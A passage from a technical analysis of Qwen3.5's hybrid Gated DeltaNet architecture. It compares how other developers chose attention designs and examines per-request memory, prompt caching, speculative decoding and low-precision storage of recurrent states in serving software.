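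Larger dense models depended less on particular blocks, but the 35B-A3B model, the only one with a mixture of experts, did not follow this trend. It is closest in design to the 397-billion-parameter model, which has 15 blocks of linear-attention layers and could divide the work among them differently again. I expect linear attention to help build queries there too, but the published experiments aren't enough to predict which blocks do this or how well the model would perform without them.

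## What developers report from building large models

No controlled comparison comes near the size of Qwen3.5, but several companies have trained models of similar size or larger and explained their choice of attention. These accounts come from people who saw the whole training run, and they cover a scale that academic groups can't afford. But a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, size and post-training as well as attention, which makes the effect of attention hard to isolate. Developers also have an interest in the result.

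### Qwen3-Next

Alibaba's evidence for the architecture begins with Qwen3-Next, its trial model of September 2025. Training it took 9.3 percent of the compute used for Qwen3-32B, and it scored higher on most benchmarks. Little of the reduction in compute can come from linear attention. Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion parameters per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion and trained on 36 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so these two differences alone would reduce it to about 4 percent of Qwen3-32B's.

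Qwen3-30B-A3B is a closer match to Qwen3-Next, because both are mixtures of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. Alibaba Cloud reports that training Qwen3-Next took less than 80 percent as many GPU hours. But Qwen3-Next was trained on only 42 percent as many tokens, so if the true figure is close to 80 percent, each token took nearly twice as much GPU time. Qwen3-Next has 2.7 times as many parameters to store and move between chips, which probably explains much of this. Alibaba gained a model that learned more from each token, and the extra experts could account for that as easily as the hybrid attention.

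The RULER results are more direct evidence about attention. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-Next beat the corresponding Qwen3-30B-A3B at every length tested, and beat Qwen3-235B-A22B at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. Both of those models use full attention in every layer. Alibaba Cloud takes this as proof of the hybrid's strength on long texts, but Qwen3-Next also introduced the output gate, which alone nearly doubled RULER scores after a context extension in Qwen's earlier gating study. The result still makes a severe loss of retrieval unlikely, since a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers outscored one with seven times as many active parameters.

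In the same post, Alibaba Cloud attributes "long-standing stability and efficiency issues" in reinforcement learning to the combination of hybrid attention and very sparse experts. It reports having solved these issues but doesn't say how much the attention contributed to them.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The strongest contrary case comes from MiniMax, a Chinese company that built a large linear hybrid before Alibaba did. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, combined full attention with a linear layer called Lightning Attention. The company went back to full attention in all 62 layers of MiniMax-M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released that October. Haohai Sun, its head of pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, an essay that MiniMax (2025) also posted on Hugging Face on 30 October.

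According to Sun, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, but at a larger scale it showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, where each step depends on the answer to the previous one. The team devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. The team had not tested whether this would hold in a still larger model.

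Sun's other reason was immature software. Linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and serving programs lacked good ways to reuse its memory of a shared prompt or to combine it with speculative decoding. Sun wrote that all of these problems looked solvable and that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention.

The warning about benchmarks applies to Qwen3.5. Qwen's 25-billion-parameter comparison included MMLU, BBH and MATH, three of the four tests on which MiniMax's problem had not shown up. In Moonshot's comparison, both linear hybrids scored nearly two points below full attention on Frames, the only test there that requires combining facts from several documents. The gap is in the direction expected from Sun's account, but it is small enough to be chance.

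As evidence against Gated DeltaNet in particular, the case is weaker, because MiniMax's linear layer was much cruder. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives its update as

Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where γ is fixed for each head. The layer adds new values without correcting old ones, and a head forgets at the same rate whatever it is reading. RetNet also has a fixed decay, and in the survey by Wang and colleagues it had almost no recall even with full-attention layers added. MiniMax-Text-01 also used full attention in only one layer of eight, half as often as Qwen3.5. Sun gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so nobody outside the company can judge its size.

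MiniMax did publish numbers in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), but they concern a different hybrid, in which sliding-window attention replaced some of the full attention. The team made these models by continuing the pretraining of full-attention models for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
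| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English from a language described in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service in telecoms, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service in retail, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The general-knowledge score does not reflect the decline in performance on long texts, which supports Sun's point about evaluation. Sun attributes this decline to the conversion. The heads that find and copy earlier text form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly rearrange them once some layers can no longer access distant text. A hybrid trained with its final layout from the start, like Qwen3.5, can form those heads in its full-attention layers.

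Xiaomi got better results with sliding windows. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid that matched or beat full attention once each head had a learnable sink, which lets the head give little or no weight to the tokens in view. But Sun denies that attention sinks had anything to do with MiniMax's failure. The two accounts are hard to reconcile from what the companies have published, and they show how much results can depend on details of training.

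### Sparse attention

MiniMax left full attention again in 2026, this time for sparse attention, in which an indexer scores the earlier text and the softmax covers only the highest-scoring parts. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its V3.2 model, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) sets it out, the score of token s for the token at position t is

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

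The sum runs over a few indexer heads, whose queries and keys are much shorter than those of the main attention. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the weights w depend on the current token. The KV cache keeps all keys and values, so a token that the layer skips now is still available at the next step, whereas a linear-attention layer can't recover what it has overwritten. However, the cache grows with the text, and the indexer still has to scan all of it.

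That scan can become the largest part of the attention computation. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a version that scores single tokens and then selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each group of heads. At a million tokens, it needs 28.4 times less attention computation than full attention. Their formula for computation gives this figure for 64 query heads and 4 index heads of 128 components each. With these settings, the indexer accounts for nearly 90 percent of the remaining computation.

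Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model with this attention on 3 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well as a model with full attention. They chose sparse softmax attention partly to reuse existing software and hardware, which fits Sun's complaint about the tools for linear attention. MiniMax-M3, which has about 428 billion parameters, uses the method in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

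DeepSeek does not use linear attention either. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 of the 41 global attention layers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash use an indexer that selects 512 entries, and the other 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. That compression reduces a text of 262,144 tokens to 2,048 entries, but the cache still grows with the text, unlike a recurrent state.

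### GLM-5 tests Gated DeltaNet and rejects it

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 in the same month as Qwen3.5 and chose DeepSeek's sparse attention. It had tried Gated DeltaNet first. In *GLM-5* (2026), the team reports replacing full attention in half the layers of an older 9-billion-parameter model and training each variant on another 190 billion tokens. These are the scores at 128,000 tokens:

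| Attention in the replaced half | RULER | RepoQA (finding a function in a code base) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original model) | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet without convolution or gates | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Sliding window, alternating layers | 44.9 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window, layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 51.2 |

The 11-point loss on RULER came from another conversion of a trained model. When Moonshot trained a Gated DeltaNet hybrid from scratch, with full attention in just a quarter of its layers, the hybrid lost only 0.8 points on RULER at the same length. The simplified layer in the GLM test also suggests that conversion contributed to the loss. It has less control over its memory than full Gated DeltaNet, yet it scored higher, probably because it could reuse the trained query, key and value weights without learning new parts. The experiment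 is good evidence that retrofitting linear attention lowers performance, but poor evidence about a model like Qwen3.5, which Alibaba designed as a hybrid.

Sparse attention is much easier to retrofit, since the original attention weights keep their function. In GLM-4.7-Flash, it lowered the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.2 to 71.4 when only the indexer was trained, but by just 0.35 points after 150 billion tokens of joint training. Because of these drops, and because a layer that attends only to selected tokens can always miss a relevant one, the GLM-5 team's description of the method as "lossless by construction" is too strong. In GLM-5, the conversion raised accuracy on one set of questions about long documents from 79.7 to 86.0, but lowered it from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps.

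### Linear and sparse attention together

Six months later, Z.ai adopted linear attention after all. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's refinement of Gated DeltaNet, and 11 layers of sparse attention. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, reports 3.0 times less attention computation than GLM-5.3 and a KV cache 4.4 times smaller, both adjusted for model size. The cache reduction is roughly as expected if only 11 of the 45 layers need a cache. Z.ai had attributed the earlier losses to "unavoidable information loss" in efficient attention, and it hasn't published the experiment that changed its mind. It says it is now scaling the new recipe to larger models.

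Moonshot had committed to linear attention earlier and on a far larger scale. After the 48-billion-parameter experiments in *Kimi Linear*, it built Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Qwen3.5. The SGLang serving program's guide, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, close to three to one. Kimi (2026) says in the launch announcement that the new architecture, training methods and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. No separate figure for the attention is available. Moonshot also had to write its own prompt-caching code for the vLLM serving program, which confirms the gap in tools that Sun described but shows that developers could close it.

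In November, Moonshot replaced the full attention in those 24 layers as well. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers and uses an indexer to select up to 2,048 tokens for each of the other 24.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5: 45 linear, 15 full | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: three linear to one sparse |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 69 linear, 24 full | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 69 linear, 24 sparse |
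| Z.ai | GLM-5: sparse | GLM-5.3-Flash: 34 linear, 11 sparse |
| MiniMax | M2: 62 full | M3: 57 of 60 layers sparse |

On balance, these choices support Qwen3.5's use of linear layers. Three competing companies now use an update based on the delta rule in about three quarters of their layers, and one of them had earlier rejected it. The choices are evidence against full attention in every fourth layer, since Alibaba and Moonshot have since replaced it with sparse attention and Z.ai used sparse attention in its hybrid from the start. They also cast some doubt on Gated DeltaNet's single decay factor per head, because Moonshot and Z.ai both prefer KDA's finer control.

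The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent experiments would be. Z.ai took its linear layer from Moonshot and its sparse layer from DeepSeek, and companies also copy designs because the software already exists. Meanwhile, MiniMax and DeepSeek have found ways to handle long texts without linear attention.

### What Qwen kept and changed

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, its revision of Qwen3.5, in August 2026. The model has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and still uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. It also has 51 billion parameters in lookup tables that the server can hold in ordinary memory.

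In Qwen3.8-Next's sparse attention, the indexer averages the keys of four neighbouring tokens before scoring them, which cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter. Other developers reduce indexing work by letting neighbouring attention layers share one selection, but this suits a hybrid less well because three Gated DeltaNet layers lie between attention layers. In a test with a 35-billion-parameter model, sharing between two layers lowered RULER scores, while averaging over four tokens matched full attention with half as much indexing time. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that the attention computation becomes faster than full attention from about 64,000 tokens, so users with short prompts gain little.

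The other major change is a wider residual stream. In Qwen3.5, every layer adds its output to a single vector per token, so whatever an early layer writes competes with everything that later layers add. The new model keeps four such vectors, called branches. Each attention or expert block reads a gated average of them and adds its output y to all four:

x = ¼ Σᵢ Gᵢ ⊙ R̂ᵢ

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + sᵢy

Here R̂ᵢ is the normalised branch, Gᵢ holds a gate between 0 and 1 for each component, and sᵢ is a number between 0 and 2. The model computes Gᵢ and sᵢ from the token's four branches. In 25-billion-parameter models, this "gated residual" raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 50.9 to 54.7. That 3.8-point gain is nearly as large as the 3.9-point gain Qwen measured when it replaced full attention with the hybrid.

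Qwen traced what the branches carry in a 20-layer model and found that one mostly preserved the output of the earliest layers for much later ones. The first Gated DeltaNet layer supplied 2 percent of the input to a softmax attention layer fifteen layers later when the model had a single stream, and 14 percent when it had four branches. The softmax attention layers used these long paths more than any other layers did. Qwen3.5's softmax attention layers have no such path, so they may be getting less from the early Gated DeltaNet layers than they could use.

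The finished base model beats the previous, much larger 397-billion-parameter model on 8 of 14 pretraining benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the others. Its simple average score is 76.8, compared with 76.2 for the larger model. It has about a third of the active parameters and was trained on about a third of the tokens, so its training took roughly a ninth of the computation. The larger model appears in the score table as Qwen3.7-Plus-Base. It has the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B but isn't necessarily the base model of that release.

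The result shows that Alibaba could have reached the same scores with far less computation, but it doesn't test whether linear attention was a good idea, because both models use Gated DeltaNet. Sparse attention can't explain the saving, since Qwen introduced it only in the last stage of pretraining and it changed the loss by about 0.0001. A comparison over the first 276 billion training tokens, with the same data and optimiser, is a better guide. Adding the gated residual to the Qwen3.5 structure lowered the loss by 0.026, while the complete new design, with the lookup tables and a refined residual, lowered it by 0.058, or about 5.6 percent in perplexity. Sun's doubts about evaluation apply here too, because none of the 14 benchmarks tests long texts and all the scores predate post-training.

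### Stability under stress

Qwen also ran its stress tests, which use excessive learning rates, on the gated residual and with a different optimiser. The tests imitate large training runs, which take many more steps at a high learning rate than small runs do. The team counted a loss spike whenever a step's loss exceeded the median of the surrounding 201 steps by more than 0.1. It also counted how often the software clipped the gradient for being too large.

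| Structure and optimiser | Spikes per 10,000 steps, double rate | Spikes per 10,000 steps, fourfold rate | Steps with clipping, fourfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with AdamW | 4.3 | 183 | 213 of 19,932 |
| Qwen3.5 with Muon | 0.2 | not reported | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Muon and gated residual | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The headline contrast between frequent spikes and none compares the first and last rows, which differ in both structure and optimiser. The middle row has the old structure with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each matrix update across directions. That run never needed clipping, even at the fourfold rate. Much of the instability therefore came from combining AdamW with the old structure.

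The gate still helps on its own. With AdamW at three times the best learning rate, adding only the gate cut the number of steps with clipping from 256 to 20. At the normal learning rate of the production run, adding the gated residual to the Qwen3.5 structure with Muon lowered the median gradient norm from 0.097 to 0.053. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then completed its full training without a loss spike.

The older design had a thin safety margin in these tests, but they don't show that Gated DeltaNet is the cause, because it is present in every row of the table. The margin matters mainly to developers who want to train a larger model of the same kind or use a higher learning rate. In a 156-billion-parameter test of the new design, the gradient norm stayed below half the clipping threshold even at 3.7 times the learning rate prescribed by the Qwen3.5 recipe.

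## Memory per request and how serving software manages it

For each request, a server keeps the KV cache of the 15 full-attention layers and the recurrent states of the 45 Gated DeltaNet layers in memory. Only the cache grows with the text, so serving software has to manage the two differently.

### What one request occupies

The KV cache grows by

15 layers × 2 (key and value) × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 30,720 bytes per token

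Serving software usually stores each number of a recurrent state in 4 bytes, so at any text length the states take

45 layers × 64 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 189 MB

The buffers of the short convolutions add only about 3 MB. The last column of the table shows the cache that the model would need with full attention in all 60 layers:

| Tokens in the text | KV cache | Recurrent states | Total | Full attention throughout |
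|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.02 GB | 0.19 GB | 0.20 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 2,048 | 0.06 GB | 0.19 GB | 0.25 GB | 0.25 GB |
| 32,768 | 1.0 GB | 0.19 GB | 1.2 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 262,144 | 8.1 GB | 0.19 GB | 8.2 GB | 32 GB |

On texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the linear-attention layers use more memory than full attention would. The break-even point is this high partly because 16 query heads share each key and value. This sharing saves more memory than the hybrid layout does. Without the sharing, the cache would be 16 times as large, or 129 GB at 262,144 tokens.

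A server can lose some of this saving when it splits the model across chips. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each chip some of the heads in every layer. Eight chips can divide the 64 states evenly, but there are only two key-value heads, so four chips hold a copy of each and the cache takes four times as much memory in total. vLLM's deployment guide, *Qwen/Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, uses a different layout for high throughput, in which each chip runs the attention layers for its own requests and only the experts are spread across all eight.

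The states also add memory traffic. Each decode step reads and rewrites all 189 MB per request, which is as much traffic as reading the KV cache of a 12,288-token text. For 256 users on eight H200 chips, this takes at least 2.5 milliseconds per step, on top of the 20 or more for reading the experts. *ReplaySSM*, a post on faster decoding for recurrent layers, reports a larger effect in Nvidia's hybrid Nemotron-3-Super. At a batch size of 256, updating the states took more time than any other part of the step at context lengths up to about 100,000 tokens.

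### Two pools of memory

Serving programs divide the memory for KV caches into small blocks and give a request more of them as its text grows. A recurrent state needs a single slot of fixed size from the start. The program must therefore track both blocks and slots, and it can't admit a new request if either has run out. On a single AMD chip, for example, vLLM has room for about 296 state slots. Its default limit is 1,024 simultaneous requests, so the server won't start until the user lowers the limit.

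TokenSpeed, an open-source serving program, keeps two separate pools. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) describes how it handles a state slot:

1. When a request arrives, the program allocates a slot.
2. Prefill fills the slot, or the program copies in a saved state.
3. Each decode step overwrites the state in place.
4. When the request ends, or the program interrupts it, the slot returns to the pool.

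A returned slot still contains numbers from the previous request, and the model would use them as memory for the next one. TokenSpeed prevents this by filling each slot it assigns with zeros or a copy of a valid state. If separate machines handle prefill and decode, the program has to send the cache and the states between them.

vLLM instead uses blocks of one size for both kinds of memory. In its announcement of support for Qwen3-Next, vLLM explains that it adjusts the number of tokens per cache block until one block takes as much memory as one linear-attention layer's state. In Qwen3.5-9B, this comes to 528 tokens. By the same calculation, it would be about 2,100 tokens in the 397-billion model if one chip held the whole layer.

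A request may also need more than one slot. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when SGLang, another serving program, ran Qwen3.8-27B with its official settings, the pool of states took up more memory than the model's weights at 70 simultaneous requests. One set of states for that model takes about 151 MB and the weights take about 54 GB, so SGLang must have reserved about five sets per request. It uses the extra slots for scheduling and for saved states. In the 397-billion-parameter model, five sets would take as much memory as the KV cache of a 30,720-token text.

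SGLang lets users choose how much memory to use for this. The default mode for Qwen3.5 uses fewer slots. The alternative uses more slots to prepare the next step while the chip is still working on the current one and to save states where prompts diverge. It gives better throughput if memory is plentiful, but otherwise the extra slots can reduce how many requests the server can handle at once.

### Reusing a shared prompt

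Many requests begin with text that the server has already processed, such as a system prompt, a document or an earlier conversation. Reusing the cached results lets the server skip most of the prefill. In PyTorch's test of TokenSpeed, simulated agents started with 50,000 tokens and added 800 at each turn, and the cache supplied more than 90 percent of the input on average.

Suppose two users ask different questions about the same document. After the first request, the KV cache holds the document, the first question and the answer. The server can keep the entries for the document and drop the rest, because each entry belongs to one token. But the recurrent states already combine the document with the first question. *HiState* (2026) points out that unless the server has a saved state from the end of the shared text or earlier, it must recompute the whole text, even if its KV cache is still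 available.

The server can't calculate the earlier state from the later one alone. In the earlier example with two keys, writing the value 5 at full strength changed the state from (3, 0) to (4.92, 2.56). The same write would also change (3.6, 0.8) to (4.92, 2.56), so either state could have come before. At lower write strengths, the server could reverse the update if it had kept every key and value, but it would have to divide by α(1 − β) at each step, which magnifies rounding errors.

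Serving programs therefore save copies of the states, called checkpoints, at selected positions, but memory limits how many they can keep. For a text of 262,144 tokens in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, saving a checkpoint every 16 tokens, a common block size for KV caches, would take about 3.1 TB. Saving one every 2,100 tokens would take 24 GB, three times as much as the KV cache.

With fewer checkpoints, the server must recompute more tokens. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (Shirokikh and Nikolenko, 2026) proves that even spacing is best if a new request is equally likely to diverge at any point. With M evenly spaced checkpoints in a text of N tokens, the server recomputes about N / (2(M + 1)) tokens on average. Fifteen checkpoints in a text of 262,144 tokens would take 2.9 GB and leave an average of 8,192 tokens to recompute.

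Real requests are more predictable. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) examined chats, agent sessions, questions about documents and a search over solutions to mathematics problems. Between 79 and 100 percent of the reusable tokens were in shared text that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn. vLLM saves states only at multiples of its block size, so on Qwen3.5-9B it recomputed 2 to 8 percent of the tokens that an ideal cache would have reused.

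A prefill pass normally leaves only the state after its last token, so saving a checkpoint at an exact earlier position requires the program to end the pass there and start another for the remaining tokens. In three of the four workloads, this increased the number of prefill steps by 44 to 86 percent. FrontierReplay instead lets the pass run to the end, records the inputs to the recurrent layers, and then recomputes only the recurrence up to the checkpoint. On Qwen3.5-9B, this recomputation takes 3.9 microseconds per token plus a fixed 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 54 microseconds per token for the full model. The resulting state is identical to the one from an ordinary prefill. FrontierReplay cut the median wait for the first token by 16 to 89 percent compared with earlier exact methods, depending on the model and workload.

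Servers can also save memory by using an approximate state. Yu and colleagues, who erased the states of fast-forgetting heads in Qwen3-Next, used the same idea to shrink checkpoints. More checkpoints then fit in memory, and the average wait for the first token fell by about a quarter. Total request time fell by only 5 percent because most of that time is spent decoding.

*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) proposes storing no checkpoints and rebuilding the states from the most recent tokens instead. Liu and colleagues had found almost no loss from a similar method at 16,000 tokens. But Wang and Wang, whose method competes with this one, measured accuracy losses of 13 to 17 percent at 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. I would use an exact method wherever the answer depends on instructions far back in the text. The software is still maturing, and vLLM labels its prompt reuse for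 Qwen3.5 experimental.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Qwen3.5 has a multi-token prediction module, a small network that predicts the tokens after the next one. Such a module takes the main model's latest vector and the newly chosen token, and predicts the token that follows. It can then use its own prediction to make another. Qwen describes the module in the model card only as "trained with multi-steps", which presumably means that training included such chains of predictions.

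The server uses these guesses for speculative decoding. With three guesses, one round works as follows:

1. The module guesses the next three tokens.
2. The full model processes the latest confirmed token and the three guesses in one pass, which gives its own prediction after each of them.
3. The program accepts the guesses in order until it rejects one.
4. It adds one token from the full model's own prediction at that point, so each round produces between one and four tokens.

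Speculation doesn't change what the model writes, apart from rounding. If the model always picks its most probable token, the program accepts a guess only if it is that token. If the model samples at random and the module proposes its single best guess, the program accepts the guess with the probability p that the full model gives it. After a rejection, it draws a different token from the full model's distribution. Any other token to which the full model gives probability r is therefore chosen with probability (1 − p) · r/(1 − p) = r, the same as without speculation.

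If each guess is correct with probability a, given that the earlier ones were, k guesses produce on average

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens per round. For a = 0.8 and three guesses, this is (1 − 0.8⁴) / 0.2 = 2.95. Longer chains soon stop helping, since even an unlimited number of guesses would produce only 5 tokens per round.

Published measurements are somewhat higher than 2.95:

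| Model | Text | Guesses | Tokens per round | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | programming by agents | 3 | 3.2–3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | mixed prompts | 3 | 3.24 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | five benchmarks | 4 | 4.06 | 5 |

The first row comes from an Nvidia test in vLLM's guide, the second from Ghantasala's *TreeWY* (2026), and the third from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. An average of 3.24 corresponds to a = 0.86. Predictable text yields more tokens per round. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next produced 4.29 on competition mathematics but 3.44 in open-ended conversation.

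### What a rejected guess costs

By the time the program rejects a guess, the full model has already processed it. To remove rejected guesses from the KV cache, the program only has to move a pointer back, and the next tokens overwrite the rejected entries. The recurrent states already include all three guesses and can't be rewound, so the program has to restore them to what they were just after the last accepted token.

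vLLM and SGLang normally solve this by saving a copy of the states after every guess, so a request with three guesses needs four sets of states. Ghantasala puts this at 360 MiB for the 397-billion model with 2-byte numbers. With 4-byte numbers it is 755 MB, as much as the KV cache of 24,576 tokens. In *ReplaySSM*'s tests with four guesses, the extra copies cut the largest possible batch to about a quarter of its size. TokenSpeed avoids copying the accepted state by recording which slot holds it, but it still needs a slot for every guess.

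Newer methods save small vectors instead of whole states. They treat the guesses as a short chunk and compute the correction each one would write to the state, as in prefill. The program can then rebuild the state after any guess using the corrections, the keys and the decay factors. A correction has 128 numbers per head, compared with 16,384 for a state.

Ghantasala tested this method on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with eight B200 chips. With 256 simultaneous requests and a tight memory limit, it raised throughput by 15 percent over saving full copies. Across the tests of this model, the program interrupted 51 requests for lack of memory, compared with 909 when it saved full copies. With more memory available, the two methods had about the same throughput at 256 requests, and the new one was 7 percent slower with a single request. The new method therefore helps mainly when a server handles many requests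 with little memory to spare.

*ReplaySSM* keeps the corrections in a buffer for several rounds and writes the full state only when the buffer is full. In its tests, which included Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, speculative decoding reached 1.87 to 1.96 times the throughput of ordinary decoding at the largest batch sizes. vLLM's existing method was slower than ordinary decoding at those sizes. The buffer also made ordinary decoding in Qwen3.5 models 20 to 27 percent faster at a batch size of 256, because most steps read the old state without rewriting it.

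### Why the gain is often smaller than the number of accepted tokens

Three accepted tokens per round would triple the speed if checking several tokens took no longer than generating one. This is nearly true for a small dense model serving one user, because the chip spends most of its time fetching weights that all the tokens share. In a mixture of experts, the extra tokens also use other experts. If the router chose experts at random, a pass over four tokens in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would use 39 experts per layer instead of 10 and read 2.3 times as many weights. At 3.24 tokens per round, the speed would then rise by only about 40 percent.

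The measured gain for one user is much better. PyTorch reports that multi-token prediction raised TokenSpeed's throughput on the 397-billion-parameter model by 100 to 159 percent. Neighbouring tokens probably share many experts, and part of each step's time doesn't depend on the number of tokens. But with 64 users and answers of about 1,000 tokens, the gain was close to zero or slightly negative. With answers longer than 4,096 tokens, it was 38 to 90 percent at batch sizes of 32 and 64. Extra experts can't be the main reason for the poor result on short answers, because a batch of 64 already uses most of them. By the same random estimate, adding three guesses per user would raise the number of experts used per layer from 367 to 509, or by 39 percent.

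Checking more guesses can slow decoding. *HybridSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that checking 16 tokens instead of 4 took 71 percent longer in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but only 4 to 6 percent longer in a dense 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Nearly all the increase came from the state updates and the additional experts. Before each pass, the paper's program estimates which guesses are worth checking. Together with faster state updates, this made decoding for one user 1.75 to 1.88 times as fast as without speculation, and about 30 percent faster than checking every guess.

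Even without experts, the gain can be small. *SpecLA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters and only Gated DeltaNet layers. Purpose-built software made the model 1.70 times as fast on school mathematics but only 1.06 times as fast on HumanEval programming problems.

Software for a particular chip can also waste the benefit. vLLM gives these decoding speeds for one user of the 397-billion model on a single AMD chip, in tokens per second:

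| Setting | 200-token prompt | 2,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 119 | 119 | 119 | 117 |
| Three guesses, ordinary KV cache | 198 | 164 | 125 | 80 |
| Three guesses, 8-bit KV cache | 219 | 201 | 209 | 188 |

The middle row comes from a slightly different chip, the MI350X rather than the MI355X, but the pattern is still clear. At 30,000 tokens, speculation made decoding slower with the ordinary cache but kept most of its speedup with the 8-bit cache. An increase in rejected guesses is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, since changing the cache format removed most of it.

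vLLM's recommended settings reflect these trade-offs. For low latency, the guide uses one guess. For high throughput, it leaves speculation off, because the guesses take up cache capacity. Users with many simultaneous requests should therefore test speculation on their own workload before relying on it.

### Storing the states in fewer bits

The 4-byte format is a precaution against rounding errors. A key or value in the KV cache is rounded once and then stays the same, while a state is rounded again after every token. *STEPQuant* and Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, both derive how the error E develops:

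Eₜ = αₜEₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + εₜ

Here εₜ is the new rounding error. The old error shrinks by the decay factor, and the delta rule further reduces the part along the current key. The heads with the longest memory need the most precision because their errors build up the most. If we ignore the delta rule, independent errors build up to about 2.3 times the size of one rounding error in a head with α = 0.9, and about 22 times in a head with α = 0.999.

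Ordinary rounding can also stop a state from decaying. With α = 0.999, each step should shrink a number by 0.1 percent. In bfloat16, that is less than half the distance to the next representable number, so rounding to the nearest value returns the old number. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a built-in instruction for stochastic rounding.

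These errors matter in long answers. Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on seven sets of reasoning, programming and instruction-following tasks, with answers of up to 65,536 tokens:

| Format of the states | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 80.6% |
| Plain 8-bit | 71.9% |
| Plain 6-bit | 45.0% |
| Plain 4-bit | 12.7% |
| STEPQuant, about 6.4 bits on average | 80.6% |

STEPQuant gives more bits to heads with large, long-lasting errors and fits separate scales to the rows and columns of each state. It uses about a fifth of the 32-bit format's memory with no measurable loss of accuracy. Nazari and colleagues also got good results at 8 bits on Qwen3.5-9B by protecting the slowly decaying heads and using stochastic rounding. Their main measurements covered only 2,048 tokens, so the longer test is stronger evidence. *PACE* (2026) reduces the errors by rounding the state only once every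 few tokens and buffering the tokens in between. On the three larger of the four Qwen models tested, its mixed 4- and 8-bit version nearly matched the accuracy of a rival 8-bit method with about two thirds of the memory.

None of these tests used the 397-billion-parameter model. SGLang already recommends 2-byte states for it on AMD chips, in bfloat16, and one of vLLM's Nvidia configurations uses a different 2-byte format. Compressing the states to a fifth of their size would save about 150 MB per request. This would help a server with hundreds of short conversations or many checkpoints, but it is less than 2 percent of the memory needed for a text of 262,144 tokens. An 8-bit KV cache would save 4 GB at that length, but SGLang warns that its 8-bit cache may noticeably reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, because the released 8-bit versions of the model don't include the scaling factors the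 cache needs.

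## Alibaba's reported gains in decoding throughput

In its release post, Alibaba Cloud gave Qwen3.5's decoding throughput as a multiple of two older models' throughput at two context lengths:

| Compared with | 32K tokens | 256K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (more than 1 trillion parameters) | 8.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.5 | 7.2 |

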